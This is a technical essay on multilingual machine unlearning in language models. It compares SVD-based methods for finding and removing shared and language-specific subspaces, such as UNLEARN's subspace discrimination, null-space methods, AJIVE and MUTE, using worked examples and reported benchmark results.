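Removing these directions affects every non-English language at once and can improve the answers. It can also affect English, where R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's MGSM score rose from 79.2 to 84.8. The two-sided removal test checks a different prediction, that removing the Hindi residual of a fact should make the model lose that fact in Hindi and change little else. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore neither support nor contradict that prediction.

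Removing only the direction along which Hindi deviates from the average would not solve this. The centroids' deviations from their average sum to zero, so if Hindi deviates in one direction, at least one other language must deviate partly in the opposite direction. In the two-language example, both languages deviate along the single direction (0, 1), so deleting it changes both.

A more basic problem is that a centroid averages over thousands of texts, so anything specific to one fact nearly disappears from it. If the model has a direction specific to an invented author's birthplace in Hindi, the Hindi centroid will hardly show it. Finding that direction requires activations from Hindi questions about the author and from Hindi questions about something else.

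### Directions from forget and retain data

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes using SVD in unlearning to find directions to suppress in activations from the forget set and directions to protect in activations from the retain set.

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, combined the two to make image classifiers forget a class, such as cats. They ran a small sample of images from the forget class and the other classes through the network, recorded the inputs to each layer, and applied SVD to each group. They weighted each direction by its importance,

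λᵢ = ασᵢ² / ((α − 1)σᵢ² + Σσⱼ²)

where σᵢ is the direction's singular value. With α = 1, the weight is the direction's share of the total energy. A larger α brings all the weights closer to 1. The weighted directions give a matrix P_f for the forget class and P_r for the rest. Kodge and colleagues then removed from P_f what it shares with P_r, and edited every layer to suppress the remainder. They chose separate values of α for the two groups by trying several combinations.

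On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method needed only about 1,500 images. A vision transformer's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 80.6% to 0.2% on average, while its accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.0% to 78.5%.

Overlap between the two groups still causes damage. Suppose the retain inputs lie along (1, 0), the forget inputs lie along (0.6, 0.8), and all the weights are 1. The rule, as Kodge and colleagues write it, finds an input's component along the forget direction and subtracts from the input the part of that component outside the retain direction. The forget input (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), as intended. But the retain input (5, 0) has a component of (1.8, 2.4) along the forget direction, so the rule subtracts (0, 2.4) and leaves (5, −2.4).

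Kodge and colleagues say that the method assumes the forget and retain data have clearly different distributions. Like Unmerge, it therefore has difficulty with random subsets of the training data, and probably with TOFU.

### Editing the weights or projecting the input

Kodge and colleagues estimated their directions from activations but removed them from the weights. They could do this because the two operations are equivalent. If the columns of Q are the directions to remove, then for any input x

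W(I − QQᵀ)x = W(x − QQᵀx)

On the left, the edited matrix receives the original input, while on the right, the original matrix receives the projected input. In the first worked example, the edited matrix turned the input (2, 1) into (0, 1). The original W also gives (0, 1) when it receives the projected input, (0.8, −0.6).

The equivalence holds for one matrix at a time. In a transformer, several matrices take the same hidden state as input, and a copy of it also bypasses each layer and goes on to the next. Editing one matrix removes the directions' effect on that matrix's output only. To match the effect of projecting the hidden state, one would have to edit every later matrix that takes it as input and account for the rescaling usually applied just before each of them.

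A weight edit also applies to every token. Zhao and colleagues changed activations only at the prompt tokens, so no fixed weight edit would reproduce their experiment exactly. Nor could a fixed edit exactly reproduce a projection that runs only when the question is in Hindi.

### Protecting the retain set first

Two recent methods for language models start from the retain set. They find the directions in which retain inputs have almost no component, called the approximate null space, and allow changes only there. In the example above, the retain inputs lie along (1, 0), so the null space lies along (0, 1). An edit confined to that direction can act on the 4 in the forget input (3, 4) but cannot affect the retain input (5, 0).

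Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, leave the weights unchanged and add a correction to the hidden states:

1. Record the hidden state at the last token of every retain prompt. Keep the 75% of directions in which these states have the least energy, and let P be the projection onto them. For a retain prompt, Ph is then close to zero.
2. Append the true answer to each forget question, and separately append "I don't know". The difference between the two average hidden states is the forget direction r.
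3. Find a matrix D such that DPh is close to r for the forget questions.
4. While the model reads a prompt, calculate DPh from its last token and subtract twice that amount from the hidden states in ten layers.

This steers the model away from the answers to the forget questions and has little effect on other prompts. When Zhai and colleagues used it to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, forget quality was 0.96 and model utility stayed at 0.62. For 10% of the authors, forget quality was 0.58, again with no loss of utility.

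Removing the null-space projection lowered utility to 0.36 even at the best setting. When a random vector replaced r, utility was 0.60 and forget quality was still 0.466, well above the pass mark of 0.1. A method can therefore pass this test by disturbing the model's response to the forget questions in an arbitrary direction, so a pass is weak evidence that the chosen direction carried the facts.

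Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, add a small matrix, called an adapter, to several middle layers. For each token in the forget set, they first find the hidden state that would make the original answer more likely, then calculate an adapter that pushes the model towards the opposite vector. They allow only changes in the null space. When they made Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, forget 1% of the TOFU authors, utility barely fell, from 0.5214 to 0.5204. Forget quality rose from 0.003 to 0.054, which was the highest of the methods they tested but below the pass mark.

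Protection limits what the model can forget. Wang and colleagues point out that no permitted edit can change the forget set's hidden states if those states have no component in the null space. Enlarging the null space helps only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues raised the energy threshold tenfold, forget quality stayed at 0.054 and utility fell to 0.504.

The scores in these two papers are not comparable. When NPO, a standard method, is used to make versions of Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors, Zhai and colleagues list a forget quality of 0.79, while Wang and colleagues report about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

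### Data, cost and permanence

| Source of the directions | Data needed | Main work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after learning | Both versions of the model, or data to fine-tune on | Training, unless both versions exist | The weights |
| UNLEARN | Questions and answers for the target task | Training each layer in turn | The weights |
| Language centroids | Ordinary text in each language | Reading each text once, then a small SVD | Hidden states, while the projection runs |
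| Kodge and colleagues | Small samples of forget and retain data | Reading each sample once, an SVD per layer, trying several settings | The weights |
| Zhai and colleagues | Forget questions with answers, retain prompts | Reading the prompts, solving equations for each layer | Hidden states, while the correction runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Forget questions with answers, retain text | The same, plus a search for each forget token's target | A removable adapter |

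The correction used by Zhai and colleagues saves a modest amount of computation at this scale. Preparing it took 3.2 minutes and 14 GB of memory, and evaluation took about two more minutes. The methods that retrain all the weights took between 13 and 58 minutes, including evaluation, and 79 GB. Zhai and colleagues did not time UNLEARN.

Whether the removal is permanent depends on how one applies the directions, not on how one finds them. Anyone who can switch off a projection or take out an adapter gets the original model back. As the equivalence shows, a fixed projection can be merged into the weights. Wang and colleagues' adapter can also be merged, by multiplying it into the matrix just before it. Zhai and colleagues' correction cannot, because it uses the prompt's last token to change all the others.

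An estimate from weight updates shows what training changed, whereas an estimate from activations shows which directions are active when the model reads certain text. A very active direction may have no effect on the answer. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) maps the input direction (0.8, −0.6) to zero, but SVD of the activations would still rank that direction as important if the forget set activated it strongly.

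Small samples also limit how many directions can be found. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so taking one hidden state per question gives at most 20 directions. Too little retain data does more harm, because the model may need some of the directions that look unused when it processes other text. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, 1,000 retain prompts with one state each leave at least 3,096 such directions.

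For a multilingual model, the languages in the retain set matter as much as its size. Zhai's and Wang's groups both tested their methods on English benchmarks. With an English retain set, these methods would treat any direction that Hindi uses and English does not as free to change, including directions that identify the input as Hindi. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that English data would protect much of what the model needs for Hindi in the middle layers, where languages vary along similar directions, but not the directions in which their centroids differ. An edit could therefore damage the model's Hindi without changing its English scores.

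## Separating the shared part from the language-specific parts

Weight updates and activations give one task subspace per language. The two-sided removal test requires splitting these subspaces into a part that all the languages share and a residual for each language. Lizzo and Heck do this with subspace discrimination, which they first designed to remove one task while protecting a similar one.

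### The discrimination formula

Let Tᵢ be the matrix that UNLEARN has estimated for the target task, and Tₒ the matrix for a similar task that the model should keep. Lizzo and Heck change each singular vector (SV) of Tᵢ as follows:

SVₘ(Tᵢ′) = SVₘ(Tᵢ) − Σⱼ [SVₘ(Tᵢ)·SVⱼ(Tₒ) / SVⱼ(Tₒ)·SVⱼ(Tₒ)] SVⱼ(Tₒ)

SVₘ(Tᵢ) is the target's m-th singular vector. The numerator measures how far it extends along the other task's j-th singular vector, and the denominator is that second vector's squared length, which is always 1. The formula subtracts the sum, which is the part of the target's vector that lies in the other task's subspace. This is the same projection as before, x − VVᵀx, with the other task's directions as the columns of V.

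Lizzo and Heck then rebuild Tᵢ′ from the new vectors and the old singular values and subtract it from the pretrained weights, so whatever the two tasks have in common stays in the model.

In the first worked example, deleting the fact along (0.6, 0.8) from W also damaged a skill that uses the input (1, 0). The matrix T for that fact has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). Discriminating the fact's input direction against (1, 0) removes its component along (1, 0), which shortens (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). T′ then has rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), and W − T′ has rows (3, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The skill's output stays at (3, 0.8) instead of falling to (0, 0.8). But protecting the skill also preserves part of the response to the fact, since the input (0.6, 0.8) still produces 1.8 in the first output, 36% of the original 5.

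Lizzo and Heck do not specify whether they use input or output directions, and the choice can matter a great deal. As in the earlier comparison of task vectors, two updates can respond to the same input direction but change different outputs. Discriminating the first update against the second by input direction would then delete the first completely, whereas using output directions would leave it unchanged.

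### Results on Llama 2 70B

Lizzo and Heck tested the step on two pairs of similar tasks. The first pair was GSM8K and a set of plain arithmetic questions, and the second was the question-answering benchmarks NarrativeQA and NaturalQuestions.

| Target → task to keep | Target score: before | Without discrimination | With | Kept task's score: before | Without discrimination | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
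| GSM8K → arithmetic | 0.483 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.991 | 0.633 | 0.956 |
| Arithmetic → GSM8K | 0.991 | 0.028 | 0.825 | 0.483 | 0.087 | 0.461 |
| NarrativeQA → NaturalQuestions | 0.778 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.680 | 0.263 | 0.628 |
| NaturalQuestions → NarrativeQA | 0.680 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 0.778 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

In three of the four rows, discrimination preserved most of the performance on the task to be kept, with little reduction in forgetting of the target task. When NarrativeQA was the target, for example, discrimination cut the loss on NaturalQuestions from 61% to 8%. The three other unlearning methods had NaturalQuestions scores between 0.229 and 0.415, so UNLEARN had no clear advantage over them until Lizzo and Heck added discrimination.

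Discrimination also makes the edit smaller, which by itself would do less damage to other tasks. Lizzo and Heck did not compare discrimination with shrinking T by the same amount. But shrinking T would probably have weakened forgetting too, and forgetting hardly changed on the question-answering pair.

### When one subspace lies inside another

The exception is the row with arithmetic as the target, where discrimination left arithmetic at 0.825. Lizzo and Heck say this is probably because the arithmetic subspace lies inside the GSM8K subspace, since word problems require arithmetic. If every direction of the target also belongs to the task to keep, the formula subtracts all of them, so T′ is zero and the edit does nothing.

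The containment can't be complete, though. If it were, T′ would be zero and arithmetic would have stayed at 0.991. Lizzo and Heck write that neither score fell, but in their table arithmetic fell by 17%. Removing GSM8K without discrimination should also have destroyed arithmetic, but arithmetic kept a score of 0.633. One possible reason is that UNLEARN subtracts a matrix, and the GSM8K matrix may be too weak along the arithmetic directions to cancel them.

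Lizzo and Heck estimated a subspace for each task with k = 16, and one 16-dimensional subspace cannot lie inside another unless the two are identical. The arithmetic subspace could be a smaller part of the GSM8K subspace only if arithmetic used fewer than 16 directions, with the rest absent or too weak to matter.

The same thing could happen with languages. Suppose the model answers a question about an author in Spanish using only directions that it also uses in English, while English has a few extra ones. Then:

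- Discriminating Spanish against English gives zero, so this method cannot remove the fact from Spanish alone.
- Deleting all the English directions removes the fact from Spanish as well.
- Deleting only the extra English directions can affect English and leave Spanish intact.

Spanish would have no residual, so half of the two-sided removal test would not apply to it. In practice, an estimate would still produce a small residual made of noise. Removing it would do nothing, which an experimenter could mistake for evidence against the prediction. Checking the size of each residual before removing it would help avoid this mistake.

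An average measure of overlap can fail to show whether two subspaces are identical or one merely contains the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama does sums with months and weekdays, notes that its average similarity equals 1 in both cases. Measuring the overlap as a share of each subspace separately avoids this problem. If a two-dimensional Spanish subspace lies inside a four-dimensional English one, the overlap is 100% of the Spanish subspace but only 50% of the English one.

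### Using the step in reverse

Lizzo and Heck's discrimination process protects what two tasks share and removes what is unique to one. For the cross-lingual experiments, they instead needed to find what the languages share and remove it. In January 2026, they wrote that they obtained the shared subspace by "extracting the overlapping weight spaces" with the discrimination process, but they gave no formula for this and no threshold for how much overlap counts. In their October 2026 paper, they repeat the two-task formula and add that they applied it separately to the shared subspace and to each residual, but they do not explain how they found the shared subspace in the first place.

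The most natural reading is that they kept the part the formula normally subtracts. For two languages, this gives two answers. Suppose English uses the direction (1, 0) and Hindi uses (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the English vector onto Hindi's direction gives (0.64, 0.48), while projecting the Hindi vector onto English's direction gives (0.8, 0). These point in different directions, and neither lies in both subspaces. With more languages, the result could also depend on the order of comparison. Because almost any two estimated directions overlap slightly, this procedure would nearly always find something "shared".

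Statistics has standard methods that treat all the languages alike.

### Principal angles for two languages

Principal angles compare two subspaces direction by direction. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of V and U are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles can be computed directly as the singular values of VᵀU. The number of angles equal to zero is the dimension of the subspaces' intersection, as *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) explains.

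The overlap score introduced earlier is the average squared cosine, so it doesn't always show whether two subspaces share a direction. If two planes have cosines of 1 and 0, they share one direction exactly and nothing else. If both cosines are 0.707, every direction in one plane is 45° from the other plane. The overlap is 0.5 in both cases, but only the first pair has a shared direction to remove.

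Studies also average the angles differently, so their figures aren't comparable. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the mean cosine to compare the directions that encode answers in two languages. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) uses the median angle to compare separately fine-tuned translation models. It found that the models used largely the same neurons, but their main directions diverged in the upper layers. Counting the neurons two languages share would therefore not replace measuring angles.

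### Averaged projectors for many languages

Principal angles work only for pairs. For L languages, let Vₗ be an orthonormal basis for language l. The matrix VₗVₗᵀ, familiar from the projection formula, is called a projector. The average over all the languages is

P̄ = (1/L) Σₗ VₗVₗᵀ

Its eigenvectors are candidate directions, and each eigenvalue is the share of that direction's squared length that lies in a language's subspace, averaged over the L languages. An eigenvalue of 1 means the direction lies in all L subspaces. A direction that lies in one language's subspace and is perpendicular to all the others has an eigenvalue of 1/L.

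Values in between are ambiguous. With three languages, 0.667 could mean that a direction lies fully in two of the languages' subspaces and not at all in the third, or that it lies two-thirds in each. Distinguishing these cases requires checking each language separately.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained*, built a complete procedure on this idea, known as AJIVE. They wanted to separate what several kinds of measurement on the same tumours had in common from what was specific to each. Applied to languages, it would work as follows:

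1. Apply SVD to each language's matrix and keep the strongest directions.
2. Find the top eigenvectors of P̄, and keep those that pass a threshold as the shared subspace.
3. Project the shared subspace out of each language's matrix. Apply SVD to the remainder and keep the directions that are still strong enough as that language's residual.

Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, proved that the method recovers the shared subspace exactly if there is no noise and no direction is common to all the residuals. The second condition is mostly a matter of definition, since any such direction would belong in the shared subspace.

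### An example in five dimensions

Let e₁ to e₅ be five directions at right angles, and suppose that a fact has two directions in each language:

- English: e₁ and e₂
- Spanish: e₁ and e₃
- Hindi: 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₄ and e₅

The English and Spanish subspaces share e₁ exactly, and their principal angles are 0° and 90°. The Hindi direction closest to e₁ is 36.9° away from it, and the other Hindi direction is orthogonal to both the English and Spanish subspaces. No direction lies in all three subspaces, so under the strictest definition there is no shared subspace.

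The averaged projector gives a more useful answer:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Share in English | Share in Spanish | Share in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.980e₁ + 0.198e₄ | 0.912 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.815 |
| e₂ | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e₃ | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e₅ | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.198e₁ − 0.980e₄ | 0.088 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.185 |

The top direction lies between e₁ and Hindi's version of it, but closer to e₁ because two languages use e₁. The eigenvalues add up to 2, the number of directions per language.

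Software might not return e₂, e₃ and e₅, even though the table makes them look easy to identify. As *Averaging orthogonal projectors* (2012) notes, eigenvectors are unique only when their eigenvalues differ, and these three share one. Any three perpendicular mixtures of them would be equally valid. Each language's residual therefore has to come from that language's own matrix, as in the third step of AJIVE.

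Removing the top direction from English's e₁ leaves 0.039e₁ − 0.194e₄, which has length 0.198. Spanish has exactly the same remainder, so the two "language-specific" residuals still overlap. Hindi's first direction leaves a longer remainder, of length 0.430, along the same line.

These remnants are short, but they matter if the experimenter rescales every leftover vector to length 1 to form a basis. All three residuals then contain the direction 0.198e₁ − 0.980e₄, and the overlap between English and Hindi rises from 0.32 before the removal to 0.5. Projecting out the English residual would also delete a direction that lies mostly along e₄, which only Hindi used. Subtracting matrices, as UNLEARN does, is safer in this respect because a short remnant changes the weights only slightly.

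Feng and colleagues avoid most of the problem by discarding weak residuals. Dropping those shorter than 0.5 here leaves e₂, e₃ and e₅, which do not overlap. However, 4% of the squared length of the first direction for English and for Spanish, and 18% for Hindi, then belongs to neither the shared part nor the language-specific part. Neither removal would affect it, so a little of the fact might remain after both.

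### Choosing the threshold

Whether 0.912 is high enough to count as shared depends on the comparison. Feng and colleagues count a direction as shared only if it passes two tests.

The first test compares the top eigenvalue with the values obtained from many sets of random subspaces of the same dimensions. In a language model, this test would be very easy to pass, because the top eigenvalue for seven random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would be only about 0.19.

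As with pairwise overlap, the baseline should come from other updates to the same model, in this case updates that teach it a different fact in each language. A baseline from random subspaces can be much too low. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) found that versions of an image model fine-tuned on eight unrelated datasets had an average overlap of 0.179, about ten times the 0.018 expected for random subspaces.

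The second test calculates how far noise could lower the eigenvalue of a truly shared direction. If the estimate for language l is off by at most an angle θₗ, the eigenvalue should be at least 1 minus the average of sin²θₗ. With errors of up to 20° in each language, the threshold is 0.883, so the 0.912 in the example passes. With errors of up to 10°, the threshold is 0.970 and the example fails, which would mean the Hindi direction is too far from e₁ for noise to explain the difference.

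Keeping too few or too many directions per language also causes errors. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, about 80% of the shared signal was in the third-strongest direction of one dataset, so keeping only two directions missed it. Keeping one direction too many for the other dataset loosened the noise threshold so much that two unrelated directions 45° apart could pass as shared. Feng and colleagues recommend trying several cut-offs. For UNLEARN, that would mean repeating the split at several values of k and checking whether the shared subspace stays the same.

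An automatic rule may find a shared subspace where there is none. *On a minimum enclosing ball of a collection of linear subspaces* (2020) tested an SVD-based rule on simulated data with no common subspace, and the rule considerably overestimated the number of common dimensions.

### Directions that only some languages share

A split into "all languages" and "one language" has no category for a direction that English, Spanish and Italian share but Hindi does not. Feng and colleagues found this kind of partial sharing in four kinds of measurement on 616 breast tumours. They first found a pattern common to all four, then analysed what remained and found another common to three. The second pattern separated one tumour subtype from the rest almost perfectly.

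Something similar seems likely in cTOFU, where several languages share a script and much of their vocabulary. If the shared subspace includes only what every language uses, a direction common to English, Spanish and Italian will remain in all three residuals. Removing the English residual would then make the model forget in Spanish and Italian too. An experimenter could look for such directions by repeating the analysis on the residuals, as Feng and colleagues did.

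### Noise between training runs

Two training runs on related material can give very different updates. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) trained separate LoRA corrections for GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of maths word problems, and found almost no similarity between the two corrections. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 LoRA adapters, each trained on a different document. Every pair was more similar than chance would predict, but the average cosine was only 0.0066, and similarity in meaning between the documents explained about 1.5% of the variation in overlap.

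These two studies flatten each update into one vector before computing cosines, so their results do not rule out shared input directions. Still, the results suggest that one run per language is not enough. A direction that appears in the Hindi run only by accident has an eigenvalue of about 1/L, just like a direction truly specific to Hindi. Noise therefore tends to make the residuals look larger and the shared subspace look smaller.

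Training on the same facts in the same language several times, with different random seeds, would show how much of the difference between languages is noise. Suppose two English runs overlap by 0.70, and English and Hindi overlap by 0.60. The highest overlap to expect between languages is then about 0.70 rather than 1, and English and Hindi come close to it. One could also average the projectors over the Hindi runs and keep only the directions that recur before comparing languages.

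Adding more languages does not always improve the estimate of the shared subspace. Yang and Ma showed that when noise is low, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of matrices. When noise is high, the error eventually stops shrinking, because SVD distorts each estimate in a way that averaging does not cancel.

### Adding several tasks into one matrix

When there are several tasks to protect, Lizzo and Heck add their matrices into a single Tₒ and apply the formula once. The sum can lose directions that the separate matrices contain. Suppose two tasks have the same output direction but use the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal strength. Their sum has only one input direction, (0.707, 0.707). A target along (0.707, −0.707) is perpendicular to it, so discrimination leaves the target unchanged. But half of the target's squared length lies along each protected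 task's input direction, so removing the target would damage both tasks. If the two matrices had opposite signs along the same direction, they would cancel, and the formula would not protect that direction at all.

Adding the languages' matrices to find what they share can rank a direction that one language uses strongly above a direction that all of them use. Suppose three languages all use e₁ with strength 1, while English also uses e₂ with strength 5. In the sum, e₁ has a strength of at most 3, so e₂ ranks first. The averaged projector correctly ranks e₁ first, with an eigenvalue of 1 against 0.333 for e₂. *No Task Left Behind* (2025), a paper on combining fine-tuned models into one, does take its common subspace from the sum of the task matrices. It then projects that subspace out of each matrix to get the task-specific directions, and notes that these are not guaranteed to be perpendicular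 to one another.

Placing the raw matrices side by side and applying a single SVD does not fix this. Yang and Ma give an example in which two matrices share one direction exactly, with no noise, and the combined SVD still returns a slightly different direction. They fix this by first reducing each matrix to its orthonormal directions, as the averaged projector does. The same approach would work for protecting several tasks, by collecting the directions of all of them, finding a basis for their span and projecting it out.

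Ignoring strength has a drawback too, because a barely used direction counts as much as a dominant one. As a compromise, *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) finds one set of perpendicular directions for all the tasks, measures how strongly each task uses each direction, and classifies each direction as common or unique by how much its strength varies across tasks. As far as the published descriptions show, nobody has tried this on languages.

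### Why a t-SNE plot cannot establish overlap

Lizzo and Heck plotted the Aya-23 subspaces with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. Each point is one basis vector from one language's subspace, coloured by language. The plot could not establish that the subspaces overlap, even if the missing control tasks were added.

One would also expect mixed colours if the languages had nothing in common. Singular vectors from one language are at right angles to one another, so any two are √2 apart. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so vectors from different languages would also be about √2 apart. Because all the points would be about equally far apart, t-SNE would have no basis for grouping them by language. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves that in such cases the best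 arrangement can put all the points in practically the same place.

The plot can also miss real overlap. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), but t-SNE would receive four different points. Reversing a vector's sign, which SVD can do arbitrarily, moves its point as far away as possible without changing the subspace. This matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders several times and found that many individual features rarely reappeared, even though the subspaces they spanned reappeared.

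Distances in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that strongly separated data and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same plot, and that slight changes in the distances between data points can change the plot greatly.

Principal angles have none of these problems, because they depend only on the subspaces, not on the vectors chosen to describe them. Lizzo and Heck could calculate them from the matrices they already have. They call their similarity evidence correlational and base the causal claim on the results of removing each part.

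## Taking the subspace out of the model

After finding the shared subspace and the residuals, an experimenter can delete them from the weights directly, by projection or subtraction. The experimenter can instead train the model to forget the capability, using a subspace only to limit what the training can change.

### Projection and subtraction

Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and let (1, 0) be the direction to remove, which makes it the only column of Q. Projection on the output side gives

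(I − QQᵀ)W

with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). The matrix can no longer output anything along (1, 0). The input (2, 1), which used to give (7, 4), now gives (0, 4). Projecting again changes nothing.

UNLEARN computes W − T instead. Suppose its estimate T has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Then W − T has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the input (2, 1) gives (2, 4), so part of the response remains. Subtracting T a second time gives rows (−1, −1) and (1, 2). The first output for (2, 1) is then −3, so the edit has overshot and reversed the response.

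This could easily happen in a multilingual model. If the English and Spanish task matrices both contain T because the languages share it, subtracting both matrices subtracts T twice.

Projection and subtraction differ in what determines the strength of the part they remove. Projection subtracts QQᵀW, which here has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), so the strength depends on W. In subtraction, it depends on T, which may be too weak or too strong.

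Subtraction is narrower, however, because T acts only on the part of an input that lies along (2, 1). The input (1, −2) is at right angles to that direction, so its output is (1, −3) both before and after T is subtracted. Output-side projection changes this output to (0, −3), even though the input is unrelated to the task.

One can get both advantages by using T only for its directions. If the columns of U and V are T's output and input directions, the edit is

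W − UUᵀWVVᵀ

In the example, this subtracts 1.4T, which has rows (2.8, 1.4) and (0, 0). The input (2, 1) then gives (0, 4), the input (1, −2) still gives (1, −3), and repeating the edit changes nothing further. The edit would correct for an error in T's scale, but not for an error in its directions.

Projection on the input side, W(I − QQᵀ), is the operation used in the earlier examples. It has the same effect as projecting the input before multiplying it by W. Here the projected matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2), so the input (1, 0) gives (0, 0) instead of (3, 1).

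Whether the projection is applied to the input or output side of a weight matrix W can determine whether it removes a capability in one language or in all of them. Suppose a Hindi question reaches W as (1, 0), the English version reaches it as (0, 1), and the first output carries the fact. That output is 3 for Hindi and 1 for English. Projecting out (1, 0) on the input side sets it to 0 for Hindi but leaves it at 1 for English. Projecting out the first output direction sets it to 0 for both. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the fact is specific to Hindi or that it is shared, depending only on which side they projected.

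### The blending parameter α

The 2024 version of UNLEARN subtracted only T′, the task matrix after subspace discrimination. The later version blends it with the original T:

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

At α = 1, this subtracts T′ alone and protects the related task as far as discrimination can. At α = 0, it subtracts all of T, as if there had been no discrimination. Rearranging the formula shows what happens in between:

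W′ = W − T′ − (1 − α)(T − T′)

T − T′ is the part of the target's matrix that overlaps with the related task. The edit always subtracts all of T′, and α is the fraction of the overlap that stays in the model.

In the example, suppose the related task uses the input (0, 1). Discriminating by input direction changes T's first row from (2, 1) to (2, 0), and the blend gives:

| α | First row of W′ | First output for the target input (2, 1) | First output for the related input (0, 1) |
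|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (3, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The Llama 2 70B results with and without discrimination correspond to α = 1 and α = 0, respectively. An intermediate value would be most useful for a case like removing arithmetic while keeping GSM8K performance, where α = 1 left most of the arithmetic ability intact and α = 0 removed it along with most of the GSM8K performance.

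Lizzo and Heck used the blended form to remove the shared subspace and the language-specific residuals, but their October 2026 paper doesn't give the value of α, which readers need to interpret the results. If T is the whole Hindi task matrix and T′ is the Hindi residual, an edit with α = 0.8 would subtract the residual plus a fifth of what Hindi shares with the other languages. The model's English might then get slightly worse even if the residual affected only Hindi.

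### Which matrices to edit

UNLEARN edits only the attention matrices. Lizzo and Heck took this choice from the original LoRA paper and left the other matrices to future work. Each transformer layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Methods that edit single facts usually target the MLP. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats the MLP as a memory that takes in a subject and a relation, such as "the Space Needle is in", and returns the rest of the fact. If the MLP does store facts this way, editing only the attention matrices might stop the model from using a fact without deleting it.

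The matrix also determines which side to project. The query, key and value matrices in attention and the first matrices of the MLP take the hidden state as input, so a direction found in hidden states belongs on their input side. The last matrix of each block adds its output to the hidden state, so the direction belongs on its output side. Completely removing a direction from hidden states would require editing every matrix that adds to them, including the token embeddings. Otherwise, a later layer could put the direction back.

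### MUTE: choosing a layer by cross-language similarity

Li and colleagues, who ran the chemistry experiment described earlier, call their method MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure). It selects one layer and trains an unlearning update there, keeping all other weights fixed. MUTE does not remove a subspace, so its results are evidence about which layer to edit, not about whether the languages share particular directions.

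MUTE looks for layers that represent a question similarly in every language. Its first measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each language, Li and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each chemistry question and measured how similar these states were to one another. CKA compares the patterns of similarity in two languages and equals 1 if they match.

Two languages can have a high CKA while using different directions, because rotating one language's hidden states leaves the score unchanged. For example, three questions could have the hidden states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in English but (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) in Hindi. CKA would be 1, although the two languages' vectors are perpendicular.

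The second measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), would detect this difference. It is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of different questions in the same language, minus the average for different questions in different languages. In the example, it would be 1 − 0 = 1. A score near zero means hidden states do not cluster by language.

A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is below a chosen multiple of the lowest LRDS. Li and colleagues set that multiple separately for each model, partly by looking at the curve. For Llama-3.1-8B they used 2.5, which selected layers 8 to 23 of the model's 32.

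Their main unlearning method was RMU, which trains the layer to move hidden states for the forget set towards a fixed random vector while keeping those for the retain set unchanged. For RMU they chose layer 9, the earliest qualifying layer with a CKA close to the highest.

Before unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on the test questions in all seven languages, which raised English chemistry accuracy from 12% to 86%. They then trained the unlearning update on the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions. A pilot compared layer 2 with layer 30, and later runs added the layers in between:

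| Accuracy (%) | Before unlearning | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (to forget), English | 86 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 86 |
| Chemistry, German | 68 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 69 |
| History and law (to keep), English | 84 | 63 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| History and law, German | 58 | 1 | 35 | 49 | 56 | 58 |
| History and law, Hindi | 23 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
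| History and law, Italian | 62 | 0 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 62 |

Editing layer 2 badly damaged the model's German and Italian, and editing layer 30 erased almost nothing. Edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry knowledge in every language, including the four without unlearning data, and kept most of the rest. Training on German, French and Italian instead gave almost the same averages.

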